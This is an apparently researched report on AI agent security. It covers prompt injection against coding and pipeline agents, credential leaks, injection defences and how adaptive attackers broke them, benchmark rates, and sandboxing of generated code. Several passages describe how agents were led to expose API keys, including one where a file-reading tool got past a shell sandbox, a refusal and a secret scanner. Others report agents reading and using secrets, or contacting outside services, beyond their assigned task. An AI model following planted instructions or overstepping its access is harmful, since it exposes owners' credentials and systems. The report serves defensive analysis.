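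A build pipeline is a set of jobs that run automatically on events in a software project, such as a new bug report or pull request (a proposed change to the code). GitHub's version, GitHub Actions, runs these jobs on a machine called a runner. Developers designed such pipelines for fixed tasks like running tests and publishing releases, and supplied the passwords those tasks required. Many projects have since added an agent that reads the bug reports or reviews the changes. On a public project, the agent may be reading a stranger's text on a machine that can publish the project's software.

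In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack pattern that worked on three companies' agents (SecurityWeek, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). In each case the attacker put instructions in text that an outsider can post on GitHub, such as a pull request title or a comment, and the agent followed them with whatever access its runner had. In the researchers' tests, Anthropic's security review tool exposed credentials in its findings or logs, and Google's Gemini tool exposed a full API key. Neither attack required any action by the victim. GitHub's Copilot agent was also vulnerable, but a person first had to assign the attacker's bug report to it.

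All three companies confirmed the findings, but their fixes were partial. Anthropic classified the problem as critical, paid a $100 bounty and blocked the agent's access to one tool. Google added warnings to the system prompt and left the agent's tools as they were. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different text, though he had not attempted a full bypass after the fix. He argued that the fault lies in placing powerful tools and secrets in the same environment as the injected text, because that text is "context that the agent is designed to process".

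Two weeks later, Microsoft reported a separate flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code on a project's runner. When people without write access to the project could trigger the agent, Anthropic's software guarded against attacks through the shell by running shell commands in a sandbox with the secret environment variables removed. But the file-reading tool ran in the agent's main process, which still had those variables. In Microsoft's laboratory test, planted text led the agent to read its own API key with this tool. Other credentials on the runner were potentially accessible too.

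The test also got past two later safeguards, the model's tendency to refuse to reveal a credential and GitHub's scanner for text that looks like one. Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026. On May 5, Anthropic released a fix in Claude Code version 2.1.128 that stops the tool from reading the system files concerned. Anthropic's original sandbox had worked as designed, but the key was exposed because two tools that seemed to belong to one agent had different access to its secrets. A reviewer who tested only the shell would have concluded that the key was safe.

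Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service where teams store code and run builds. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that text hidden there can manipulate a coding agent into reading sensitive data. The agent works with the permissions of the developer using it to review code. Its requests look authorised because the developer is entitled to make them.

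How far an attack can reach depends on the credentials the agent runs with. A pipeline agent has the same credentials every time, so its owner can list them in advance. When an agent runs with the permissions of whoever starts it, the same hidden text might expose one project if a new employee's agent reads it and hundreds if an administrator's does. The attacker needs no access to those projects and may not know whose agent will read the text.

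### An instruction from a deceived user

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, described above, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A colleague had tricked the employee into giving Claude Code the instruction, so this was direct prompt injection. Claude Code ran with the employee's permissions, so it could read the file where Amazon's cloud tools store those credentials.

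All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the figure measures how consistently one well-disguised request succeeded and is weak evidence of how often such requests succeed in general. The exercise caused no lasting harm because Anthropic's own staff ran it under controlled conditions.

Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same instructions would have followed them too. It concludes that only limiting the environment would have worked, by blocking the outgoing request regardless of who asked for it and keeping the key file out of the agent's reach. Those limits would also stop an indirect injection, so they are useful even to a team that doesn't expect its own staff to fall for such an email.

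### Leaks with no attacker

The customer in Hardy's story may have meant no harm, and the billing records would have been lost either way. Agents can also misuse their access when nobody is trying to deceive them. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and the secrets it exposed included passwords for production systems and tokens for a human resources system.

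A complaint on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, describes something similar in Google's coding tool Antigravity. The user says the agent went far beyond the requested task, read a local file of secrets, printed the tokens for some Telegram bots, used them to contact Telegram's service and tried to send messages to several chats. Nobody has confirmed this user's account.

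The two reports suggest that a builder should ask what happens if the agent makes a bad guess. A coding agent can reasonably search for a missing setting, but the search becomes dangerous when the places it might look also contain live passwords and other people or systems can read the agent's output. Filters for malicious instructions could not have helped in either case, because neither involved any.

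### How common are real attacks?

Most of the published cases are demonstrations. Aim Security built the EchoLeak attack, Guan and his colleagues tested the three pipeline agents, and Microsoft attacked Claude Code's GitHub Action in its own laboratory. Each demonstration shows that an attack was possible against a particular version of a product. Counting them would mostly measure how many researchers were looking for attacks and where they looked.

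Google's search of public web pages, described earlier, also found direct evidence of attempts, with malicious injections on the rise. The search counted planted text, most of which may never reach an agent that could act on it. It also could not detect injections sent to private inboxes, which is how both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak would have arrived.

Microsoft began its pipeline research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories that used several vendors' agents. It gives examples but doesn't say how many attempts it saw. In one example, someone opened an issue, disguised as a feature request, on a copy of a major open-source documentation project. An agent there could search and edit files and open pull requests. The agent found the page the attacker wanted and added hidden code to it. If a maintainer or an automated process had merged the resulting pull request, the published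 page would have stolen visitors' login sessions.

This attempt got further than a planted web page that no agent reads, because a person with no right to change the project got an agent to write and submit the change. It caused no loss, since the harmful page needed approval before anyone could visit it. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to find out which text worked before either disclosing or exploiting it, so it is unclear whether they meant any harm. In August 2026, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents. Such tools could make attempts easier, but their existence is not evidence of how many succeed.

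Confirmed losses are much harder to count. Microsoft knew of no EchoLeak attacks on customers. Researchers reported ShadowLeak, and there is no public evidence that it had victims. Microsoft operates Copilot, so it is better placed than anyone else to search for past attacks. SC Media reports Microsoft as saying that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, but "no known exploitation" is the safer reading, because a search of the records could easily miss an attack in which an authorised assistant read files it was allowed to read.

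The same difficulty affects every count of losses. A company that discovers a stolen key may never learn whether the key leaked through an agent, a careless upload or an infected laptop. If it does trace the theft to an agent, it may have no duty to disclose that. Apiiro could count exactly 2,539 secrets because they were publicly visible, but the count does not show how many were used, and injection did not expose them.

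Injection attempts are real and probably increasing, but how often they cause losses is unknown. A successful attack might leave little trace, so the lack of a figure is weak evidence of safety. An agent's owner can estimate the possible damage more reliably than its likelihood by checking what each credential permits. It is also easier to set up detection in advance than to reconstruct an attack afterward. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and an alert when a key is used from a new address or for an unfamiliar purpose, which would at least tell the owner which agent to investigate.

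## How far to rely on model training and filters

An injected instruction has to influence the model before it can cause a credential to be misused, so developers try to stop it there. They train models to ignore planted instructions, mark outside text so the model can recognise it, and run separate filters over incoming text. These defences have improved a great deal, and the best models now resist nearly all attacks in tests that replay known ones. Results are much worse when the attacker can study the defence and try again.

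### Training the model and marking its input

Developers commonly train models to rank instructions by origin. The system prompt takes priority over the user's request, and an instruction inside a tool result should carry no authority. The training examples include conflicts, such as a web page with instructions to do something the user never asked for, and the training favours outputs that continue the user's task. OpenAI recalls that models without this training often obeyed an instruction that someone had edited into a Wikipedia article. Most of the attacks it now sees against ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses.

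StruQ, short for "structured queries", comes closer to the parameterised query that Willison hoped for. It puts the instruction and the data in separate fields, with reserved markers between them, and removes those markers from incoming data so that an outsider cannot forge one. It also fine-tunes a model on examples with instructions planted in the data field, where the correct output ignores them. The boundary therefore depends on how well the model learned it, whereas in a database the engine enforces it.

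SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers to the same poisoned input. One answer does the user's task and the other follows the injection, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Meta SecAlign is a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B trained this way.

Other methods change only the prompt. In spotlighting, the builder uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model to treat the two differently. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that it comes last in the context. Both methods take little effort, and a builder can add them to a model that somebody else trained.

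### Screening text before the model acts on it

A filter is a separate program that classifies text as safe or suspicious. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined four filters in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Three are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. A filter is easy to add because it needs no change to the main model. But it sees little of the text's context, so it may be unable to tell whether a calendar entry's request to notify the event coordinator is routine or an attack.

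Two further defences rely on a check the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and instructs it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of its output. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool results, since the second run didn't include the user's request.

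### How AgentDojo keeps score

Many researchers test their defences for agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with mail and a calendar, a Slack chat, travel booking and banking. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, and each test pairs a user task with an attacker's goal.

In a security test, AgentDojo inserts the attacker's text into something a tool returns, such as a calendar entry, and lets the agent run. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for example whether the agent emailed a particular address. AgentDojo also measures utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes. Without this measure, a defence that blocked everything could look perfect.

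AgentDojo comes with fixed attack texts, and a defence can score well by learning to resist only those texts. The reported success rate of these attacks against Meta SecAlign was 2%.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue against testing defences with a fixed list of attacks. Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows the defence and has plenty of computing power, so the researchers attacked twelve published defences under that assumption. Ten of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and two are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output. For most of the twelve, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

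Their automated attacks repeatedly try a text on the defended system, score the outcome and revise the text. For the agent tests, a language model wrote the revisions, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. For some other defences, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on the results of its own attempts. They also held a competition, with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people wrote injections by hand.

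Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences. StruQ failed in every case tested, usually because the injected text imitated a system prompt, which fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Against Data Sentinel, the attack redirected the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

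The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The utility scores cover the whole benchmark.

| Defence | Utility, Gemini | Fixed attack, Gemini | Adaptive attack, Gemini | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
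| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

PromptGuard barely reduced Gemini's utility, but it also stopped very few attacks. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely and was the most effective defense against the adaptive one, but it reduced the share of tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. A team could loosen PIGuard to make the agent useful again, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would remain robust.

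Keeping a defence's design secret gives little protection, as the results for MELON show. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a 76% success rate without any knowledge of how MELON worked, because it happened to find texts that took effect only in the run with the user's real request. With a description of the defence, it reached 95%.

The attacks also needed few queries. The median number before the first success was between 13 and 46 against Gemini, depending on the defence, and between 38 and 110 against GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, but the adaptive search broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. A builder who had run only the fixed attack would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini was immune.

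Human competitors did even better than the automated search. At least one of them succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both groups attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of them shared the work and the search got a single run per scenario. The best individual who tried all 29 scored 75%. Most submissions failed, and in many of the contests fewer than one in ten worked.

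Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, since injected text usually cannot change such a plan. Their result therefore applies to training, prompting and filtering. The automated search covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Meta SecAlign, and the competition added others, such as Grok 4. Developers have released several generations of models since then.

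### What newer models achieve

Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems, works with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers to maintain a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. The benchmark replays attacks that contestants wrote and that worked across several models. The attacker's goals include stealing private data, destroying files and making payments.

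The figures Schneier quoted for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.0% and 20.0% within 15 attempts, come from this benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, gives 5.5% for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, scored 16.5%, and Luna, the weakest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, scored 43.9%.

Gray Swan then added scenarios and attacks. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on the larger set, which has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% within 15 attempts, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best of the other developers' models at 9.2%. Most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%. Opus 5 scored 4.8% on the new set, more than double its July figure. The test conditions had also changed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show how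 much a rate can depend on which attacks are in the collection.

Anthropic has since released another upgrade, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September rates are for the previous model.

The most widely noticed result came from browser agents. In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5 in Claude Cowork on 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, and no attack succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described this as possibly the end of the biggest security flaw in AI agents, but noted that the result holds only with auto mode on.

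Auto mode adds two layers of protection to the model. Prompt injection probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios with both layers switched off, and in none with the most protected version of Cowork. Anthropic never ships Cowork without the probes, so the first result applies to the model alone. A builder who uses the same model in a different agent should not assume that either layer comes with it.

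### One attempt and many

An attacker who fails can often try again. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If every attempt had the same chance and none affected the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The table compares this formula with reported results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, which took them from Anthropic's system card of February 2026. They cover computer use, where the agent views screenshots, clicks and types.

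| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding (July) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The reported figure is lower in every row, most likely because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeeded in 35.6% of attempts on half the scenarios and never succeeded on the other half. The average would be 17.8%, as for Opus 4.6, but no number of attempts could break more than half the scenarios. In general, the curve $1-(1-p)^n$ flattens as $p$ rises, so its average over unequal scenarios is lower than its value at the average $p$.

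The Opus 4.6 figure of 78.6% fits this explanation. Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%. If the February test also had 14, then all 200 attempts failed in three scenarios and at least one succeeded in each of the other 11.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because a builder's agent may resemble either the three scenarios that held or the eleven that did not, and an average cannot show which. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and may have a much better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

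An attacker can also make many attempts at once by sending the same attack to many targets. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If copies of the same agent read those inboxes, their failures are far from independent, and an email that works on one copy may work on a large share of them. The total could then be much higher than the roughly two compromised agents expected if each had an independent 0.2% chance of failure.

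Seeing no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no success in 129 independent trials would be $(1-p)^{129}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 2.3%. At that rate, an agent that visited 100 hostile pages would have about a 90% chance of following the instructions on at least one. Counting all 1,290 attempts as separate trials would lower the limit to about 0.23%, but the ten attempts at each scenario are too similar to count as independent.

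The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. The September version had 110 scenarios and again produced no successes against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, but testers had developed the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them. The result is good evidence that this setup resists reused attacks, but weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker who practises against auto mode itself.

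### What a better attacker does to the same models

Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and human input. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, after training on those same scenarios. In the July card, it succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8.

By September, Gray Swan had built a stronger version, which it trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the results of both versions against four Claude models, all of which reasoned before answering.

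| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on | Scenarios broken, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The first two columns for Opus 5 cover the same model and scenarios and differ only in the attacker. The stronger attacker raised the attack success rate from 2.7% to 90.9%. Even with the probes switched on, it succeeded at least once in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern a year earlier, on a model against which replayed attacks had rarely succeeded.

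Anthropic regards this as a stress test, noting that real attackers usually don't know the target's exact set-up and that they risk detection with each attempt. Both points are fair for a company's private agent but weaker for a popular product, since an attacker can open an account, reproduce a typical task and practise unobserved. In an open-source project, the agent's configuration may even be public.

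The Fable 5.1 row includes responses from the older Opus 4.8, because Anthropic runs a classifier that passes requests about cyberattacks to that model. In the test with the stronger attacker, the classifier diverted about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though these are not a fair sample because the diverted requests may have contained the more blatant attacks. Still, a safeguard against one danger made another worse, and a builder who tested only Fable 5.1 would have missed the problem. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

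The probes cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 by about four fifths, but on Sonnet 5 by only about one fifth. Anthropic describes the probes and auto mode's action classifier as layers that an attacker has to defeat independently. But if the model and the probes failed independently of each other, the probes should have caught a similar share of successful attacks on each model. Perhaps injections subtle enough to work on Sonnet 5 also tend to escape the probes, or the probes may work less well with that model. In either case, multiplying the two layers' failure rates would underestimate how often attacks get past both. Nasr and colleagues also found that stacking several filters did not stop their attacks.

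### Are better models solving the problem?

There is a serious case that model training and filters are enough. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of injection attempts that succeeded against the unprotected browser agent fell from 31.5% to 3.7%. Current models rarely follow the crude commands used in early injections. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person does. If that is right, injection might become a minor problem that owners accept, as they accept that an employee will occasionally fall for a fraudulent invoice.

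General ability does not by itself make a model resistant to injection. In the July browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. Differences in how Anthropic trained the two models evidently mattered more than their general ability. Attackers can also use capable models. The search that broke most of the defences in 2025 used Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary commercial model, to write its injections.

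OpenAI hopes that a maximally intelligent model will resist prompt injection, but says that such resistance will not always be feasible or affordable. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI's example of a developed attack is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up on a reorganisation and includes a list of chores and an assurance that the assistant has permission to do them. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for research on the day's mail. OpenAI says that an "AI firewall", a filter between the agent and the outside world, usually misses such attacks.

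The disagreement is about whether a model can recognize an attack from the text alone. A better-trained model can learn to notice text that demands something unrelated to the user's task or imitates a system message, and the falling attack success rates suggest that models are learning to do so. But when the text is a plausible falsehood, as in the refund email from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, more training cannot supply the missing fact. The benchmarks above mostly measure whether an agent takes an action the user never wanted, so their falling rates are little evidence that models can resist false data that leads them to do the user's own task wrongly.

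On balance, the evidence supports relying on training and filters to make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but not to protect something whose loss the owner could not accept. A current model should ignore most of the pranks that Google found on public web pages. Despite their results, Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. If an agent's worst possible mistake is a misleading summary, training and filters may be enough protection.

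The hypothetical triage agent is a harder case because anyone can open ten issues and so make ten attempts. If the attacker recycles known injections, Fable 5.1's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark suggests a 0.7% chance of a break within those ten attempts. If the attacker is as good as the stronger Shade, whose rate with probes on is 12.8% per attempt, the formula gives about 75%, which is probably too high. The owner can't know which attacker will turn up, and the agent has write access to 40 repositories, so the owner should plan for the more capable one.

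A builder who uses a published rate in such an estimate should check that it describes the system they will run. In September, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier runs, marking results as "without thinking" when the models had reasoned first. For Sonnet 5 against the stronger attacker, that setting alone moves the success rate from 19.5% to 40.3%. A team should record the model version, reasoning setting, active filters and any fallback model it tested, and a change to any of them is a reason to test again.

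## Running generated code inside a boundary

Even a model that ignored every planted instruction could write a script that deletes the wrong folder. Training and filters change what an agent tends to do, but they don't limit what its code can do once it runs. A sandbox is a boundary, enforced outside the model, that limits what running code can read, write and contact.

An owner has three reasons to distrust code that a model writes. Models make mistakes, such as deleting files that a project still needs or installing malware that somebody has published under a package name the model made up. Anything the model has read can also influence the code. And a model may pursue its task past the limits its owner set, as Anthropic has seen its own models do.

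Someone reading a harmful script often can't tell whether a mistake or an attack produced it, but a boundary works the same way in either case. If the code cannot reach a folder, the folder is safe from both. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents whose design assumes that the agent is hostile, whatever the cause, and already controls everything inside.

### Model output passed straight to Python

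Python's built-in functions `exec` and `eval` run the text they receive as code. Early versions of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, used `exec` to answer mathematical questions. Language models were bad at arithmetic, so a component called LLMMathChain had the model write Python for `exec` to run. MITRE's vulnerability record *CVE-2023-29374* (April 2023) states that a prompt injection could make this component run arbitrary code. The flaw's severity score is 9.8 out of 10.

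LangChain's developers patched another component that solved problems by generating programs. In October, INCIBE's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, recorded that an attacker could bypass the patch and again run arbitrary code. The new flaw also scored 9.8.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) looked for the same mistake elsewhere in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. RCE, or remote code execution, means that an outsider can run code on someone else's machine. Their tool, LLMSmith, searches a framework's source code for paths from the functions application developers call to functions that execute code. It found 51 such paths across 11 frameworks, which led the researchers to 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17. The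 researchers give "Execute code without checking" as the cause of many of the flaws.

The researchers then tested 51 public applications that might have inherited the flaws, and attacked 17 of them successfully. They could run code on 16, and the other was open to SQL injection. On 14, an attacker could take lasting control of the server. The researchers had searched for applications likely to be vulnerable, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common the flaws were among all applications. The 34 failed attacks are also weak evidence of good security. In 13 cases the application malfunctioned, and in 10 it couldn't run code at all. Only two applications resisted because their developers had protected the place where generated code ran.

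Some programs run a model's output when they only need to read data from it. In *An investigation into code injection vulnerabilities caused by generative AI*, Hair (2024) scanned more than 4,000 Python projects for the security company Snyk. A common pattern was to use `eval` to read a model's JSON answer. Python has included a JSON parser since 2008 that reads data without running it. Before choosing a sandbox, a builder should therefore check whether the application needs generated code or only data such as a number, a list or a table.

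Software that uses language models still has long-known weaknesses. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) analysed 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that mention language-model software. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each. The researchers found no new kind of coding error specific to language models. Their keyword search was broad, and 35 of the advisories affected packages unrelated to language models.

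### Why reading the code first does not settle the matter

PandasAI, a library that turns questions about a table of data into Python, examined the generated code and rejected anything it classed as dangerous. Liu and colleagues got past these restrictions in 2023. A security team at the chip maker NVIDIA later encountered the library in one of the company's own analytics tools, and NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes what followed.

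PandasAI's filter blocked dangerous operations, but the libraries it permitted had imported other libraries, some of which offered the same operations. NVIDIA reported this in June 2024, and the maintainers released a first fix in July. On November 20, they confirmed that it stopped the attack NVIDIA had demonstrated. Five days later, NVIDIA showed them other ways around the filter. The maintainers also added a language-model check, which NVIDIA expects attackers to bypass too, and an extension that runs the code in a container.

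A better filter would not have fully solved the problem. Suppose a checker could read any program and always predict correctly whether it will delete a certain file. Someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. A checker can still be safe if it rejects every program it cannot verify, but it will also reject many harmless ones, especially those that use large libraries.

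Checking code before it runs meets practical limits well before the theoretical one. A program's effects depend on the files it finds, the replies it gets from servers and the versions of the packages it loads. The command that runs a project's tests looks the same whether the tests are harmless or malicious. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that an agent's software can examine a command before starting it, but cannot observe any programs the command then starts. An attacker can therefore use a permitted command to run a forbidden one.

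Lists of forbidden command names are weaker still, because code can rename a tool or reimplement it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses command-name matches only as signals. For example, its sandbox can detect that an agent has stopped installing packages and started running tests, then withdraw the network access that only the installation needed. The sandbox enforces this restriction regardless of the test program's name.

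Inspecting generated code is still worthwhile because it catches ordinary mistakes and crude attacks with little effort, and it can alert a person to an unexpected change. A team can tolerate inspection missing some bad code if that code runs where it can do little harm.

### What each boundary blocks and what it shares

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host computer the code inside them can reach. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls files, memory, devices and network connections. Other programs use it through system calls, such as a request to open a file. If sandboxed code makes system calls to the host's own kernel, a flaw in that kernel may give the code control of the whole machine.

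The table compares the main types. Its start-up times are approximate figures from Wang and Zheng, who were comparing other tools with their own.

| Boundary | What it blocks | What remains shared | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter | Functions and libraries on a list | The application's memory, permissions and kernel | Little delay, but useful libraries may not work |
| WebAssembly in a browser | Access to the application's server and the user's files | The user's browser, and what the web page can reach | Slow first load and fewer libraries |
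| Operating-system sandbox | Files and connections outside its rules | The host's kernel and any permitted files | About 6 to 30 milliseconds to start, and rules that need adjusting |
| Container | The host's other files and processes | The host's kernel and any shared folders | About 300 milliseconds for Docker without administrator rights, and images to maintain |
| gVisor | Most direct contact with the host's kernel | A reduced set of calls to the host's kernel | About 200 milliseconds, slower file access and some incompatible programs |
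| Virtual machine | Direct contact with the host's kernel | The hardware, the software that runs the machine and any shared folders | About 100 milliseconds for a small machine, more for a full one |

A restricted interpreter, like the one in PandasAI, runs generated code inside the application and tries to block dangerous functions. If the code reaches one anyway, it has the same access as the application. This is the weakest choice for code that strangers can influence.

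WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that run under tight limits, in a browser or elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* recommends Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to this format. The application sends the generated code to the user's browser, which runs it in the same kind of sandbox that stops ordinary web pages from reading the user's files. The two well-protected applications that Liu and colleagues found worked this way. This design suits charts and small calculations better than work on a large codebase. It also moves the risk to the browser, where the code may be able to use whatever the surrounding page can, including the user's login to that site. The page should therefore have access to as little as possible.

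Operating-system sandboxes, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux, attach rules to an ordinary process. The kernel enforces the rules on that process and every program it starts, which closes the gap that NVIDIA described in checks on single commands. These sandboxes start quickly, which helps because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At 40 commands a minute, starting a fresh container for each would add 12 seconds of waiting if each took 300 milliseconds to start, while a sandbox that starts in 30 milliseconds would add 1.2 seconds.

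Containers give a program its own view of the file system and of other processes, but they still use the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a guide to running agents on the server management system Kubernetes, says an ordinary container is too weak for generated code because the code can escape through a single kernel flaw. It suggests either gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one, or Kata Containers, which runs each workload in a small virtual machine.

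gVisor's slower operation may hardly matter to an agent, because the agent spends so much of its time waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that in a healthcare deployment gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while each model response took 500 to 3,000. Reading files in sequence took roughly 20% to 40% more effort, which a job that builds a large program would notice more.

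A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that compromises that kernel must still escape the virtual machine to reach the host. Cloud companies often use microVMs, such as Amazon's Firecracker, which are virtual machines cut down to start quickly. NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation for agents where possible and ranks gVisor's isolation between that of full virtualisation and that of a shared kernel.

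The type of boundary is only a rough guide to how well a particular product isolates code. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five products in their default settings on one server. Code inside Daytona, which uses containers, could see the host's exact kernel version, as expected. The paper also checked 14 kernel features that attackers have exploited. Code could reach 5 of them in gVisor, 7 in E2B, which uses Firecracker, and 11 in Daytona. But it could also reach 11 in Microsandbox and 12 in Arrakis, both of which use microVMs. These counts don't show that Daytona isolates code as well as Microsandbox and Arrakis do, because reaching a feature is not the same as exploiting it and the microVMs still have a second barrier.

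Outdated versions may be a more practical worry. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that when researchers coordinated disclosure of a flaw with the makers of the underlying isolation software, a fix was usually ready at once. The products built on that software took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt a fix. One of the five products used underlying software with no published vulnerabilities, but this is weak evidence of security because nobody had publicly tested that software systematically. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall. An owner who has picked a type of isolation still has to ask which version a product installs and how quickly it adopts security fixes.

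Many coding agents run with no boundary. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026. Five had no sandbox unless the user added one, and a sixth had none when it ran on the user's own machine. Claude Code had a sandbox that users could switch on. In Prasakis's informal survey of 68 coding agent users, 26 currently used a sandbox and 35 never had. The respondents were a technical group, and a third worked in security, so sandbox use among developers in general could well be lower.

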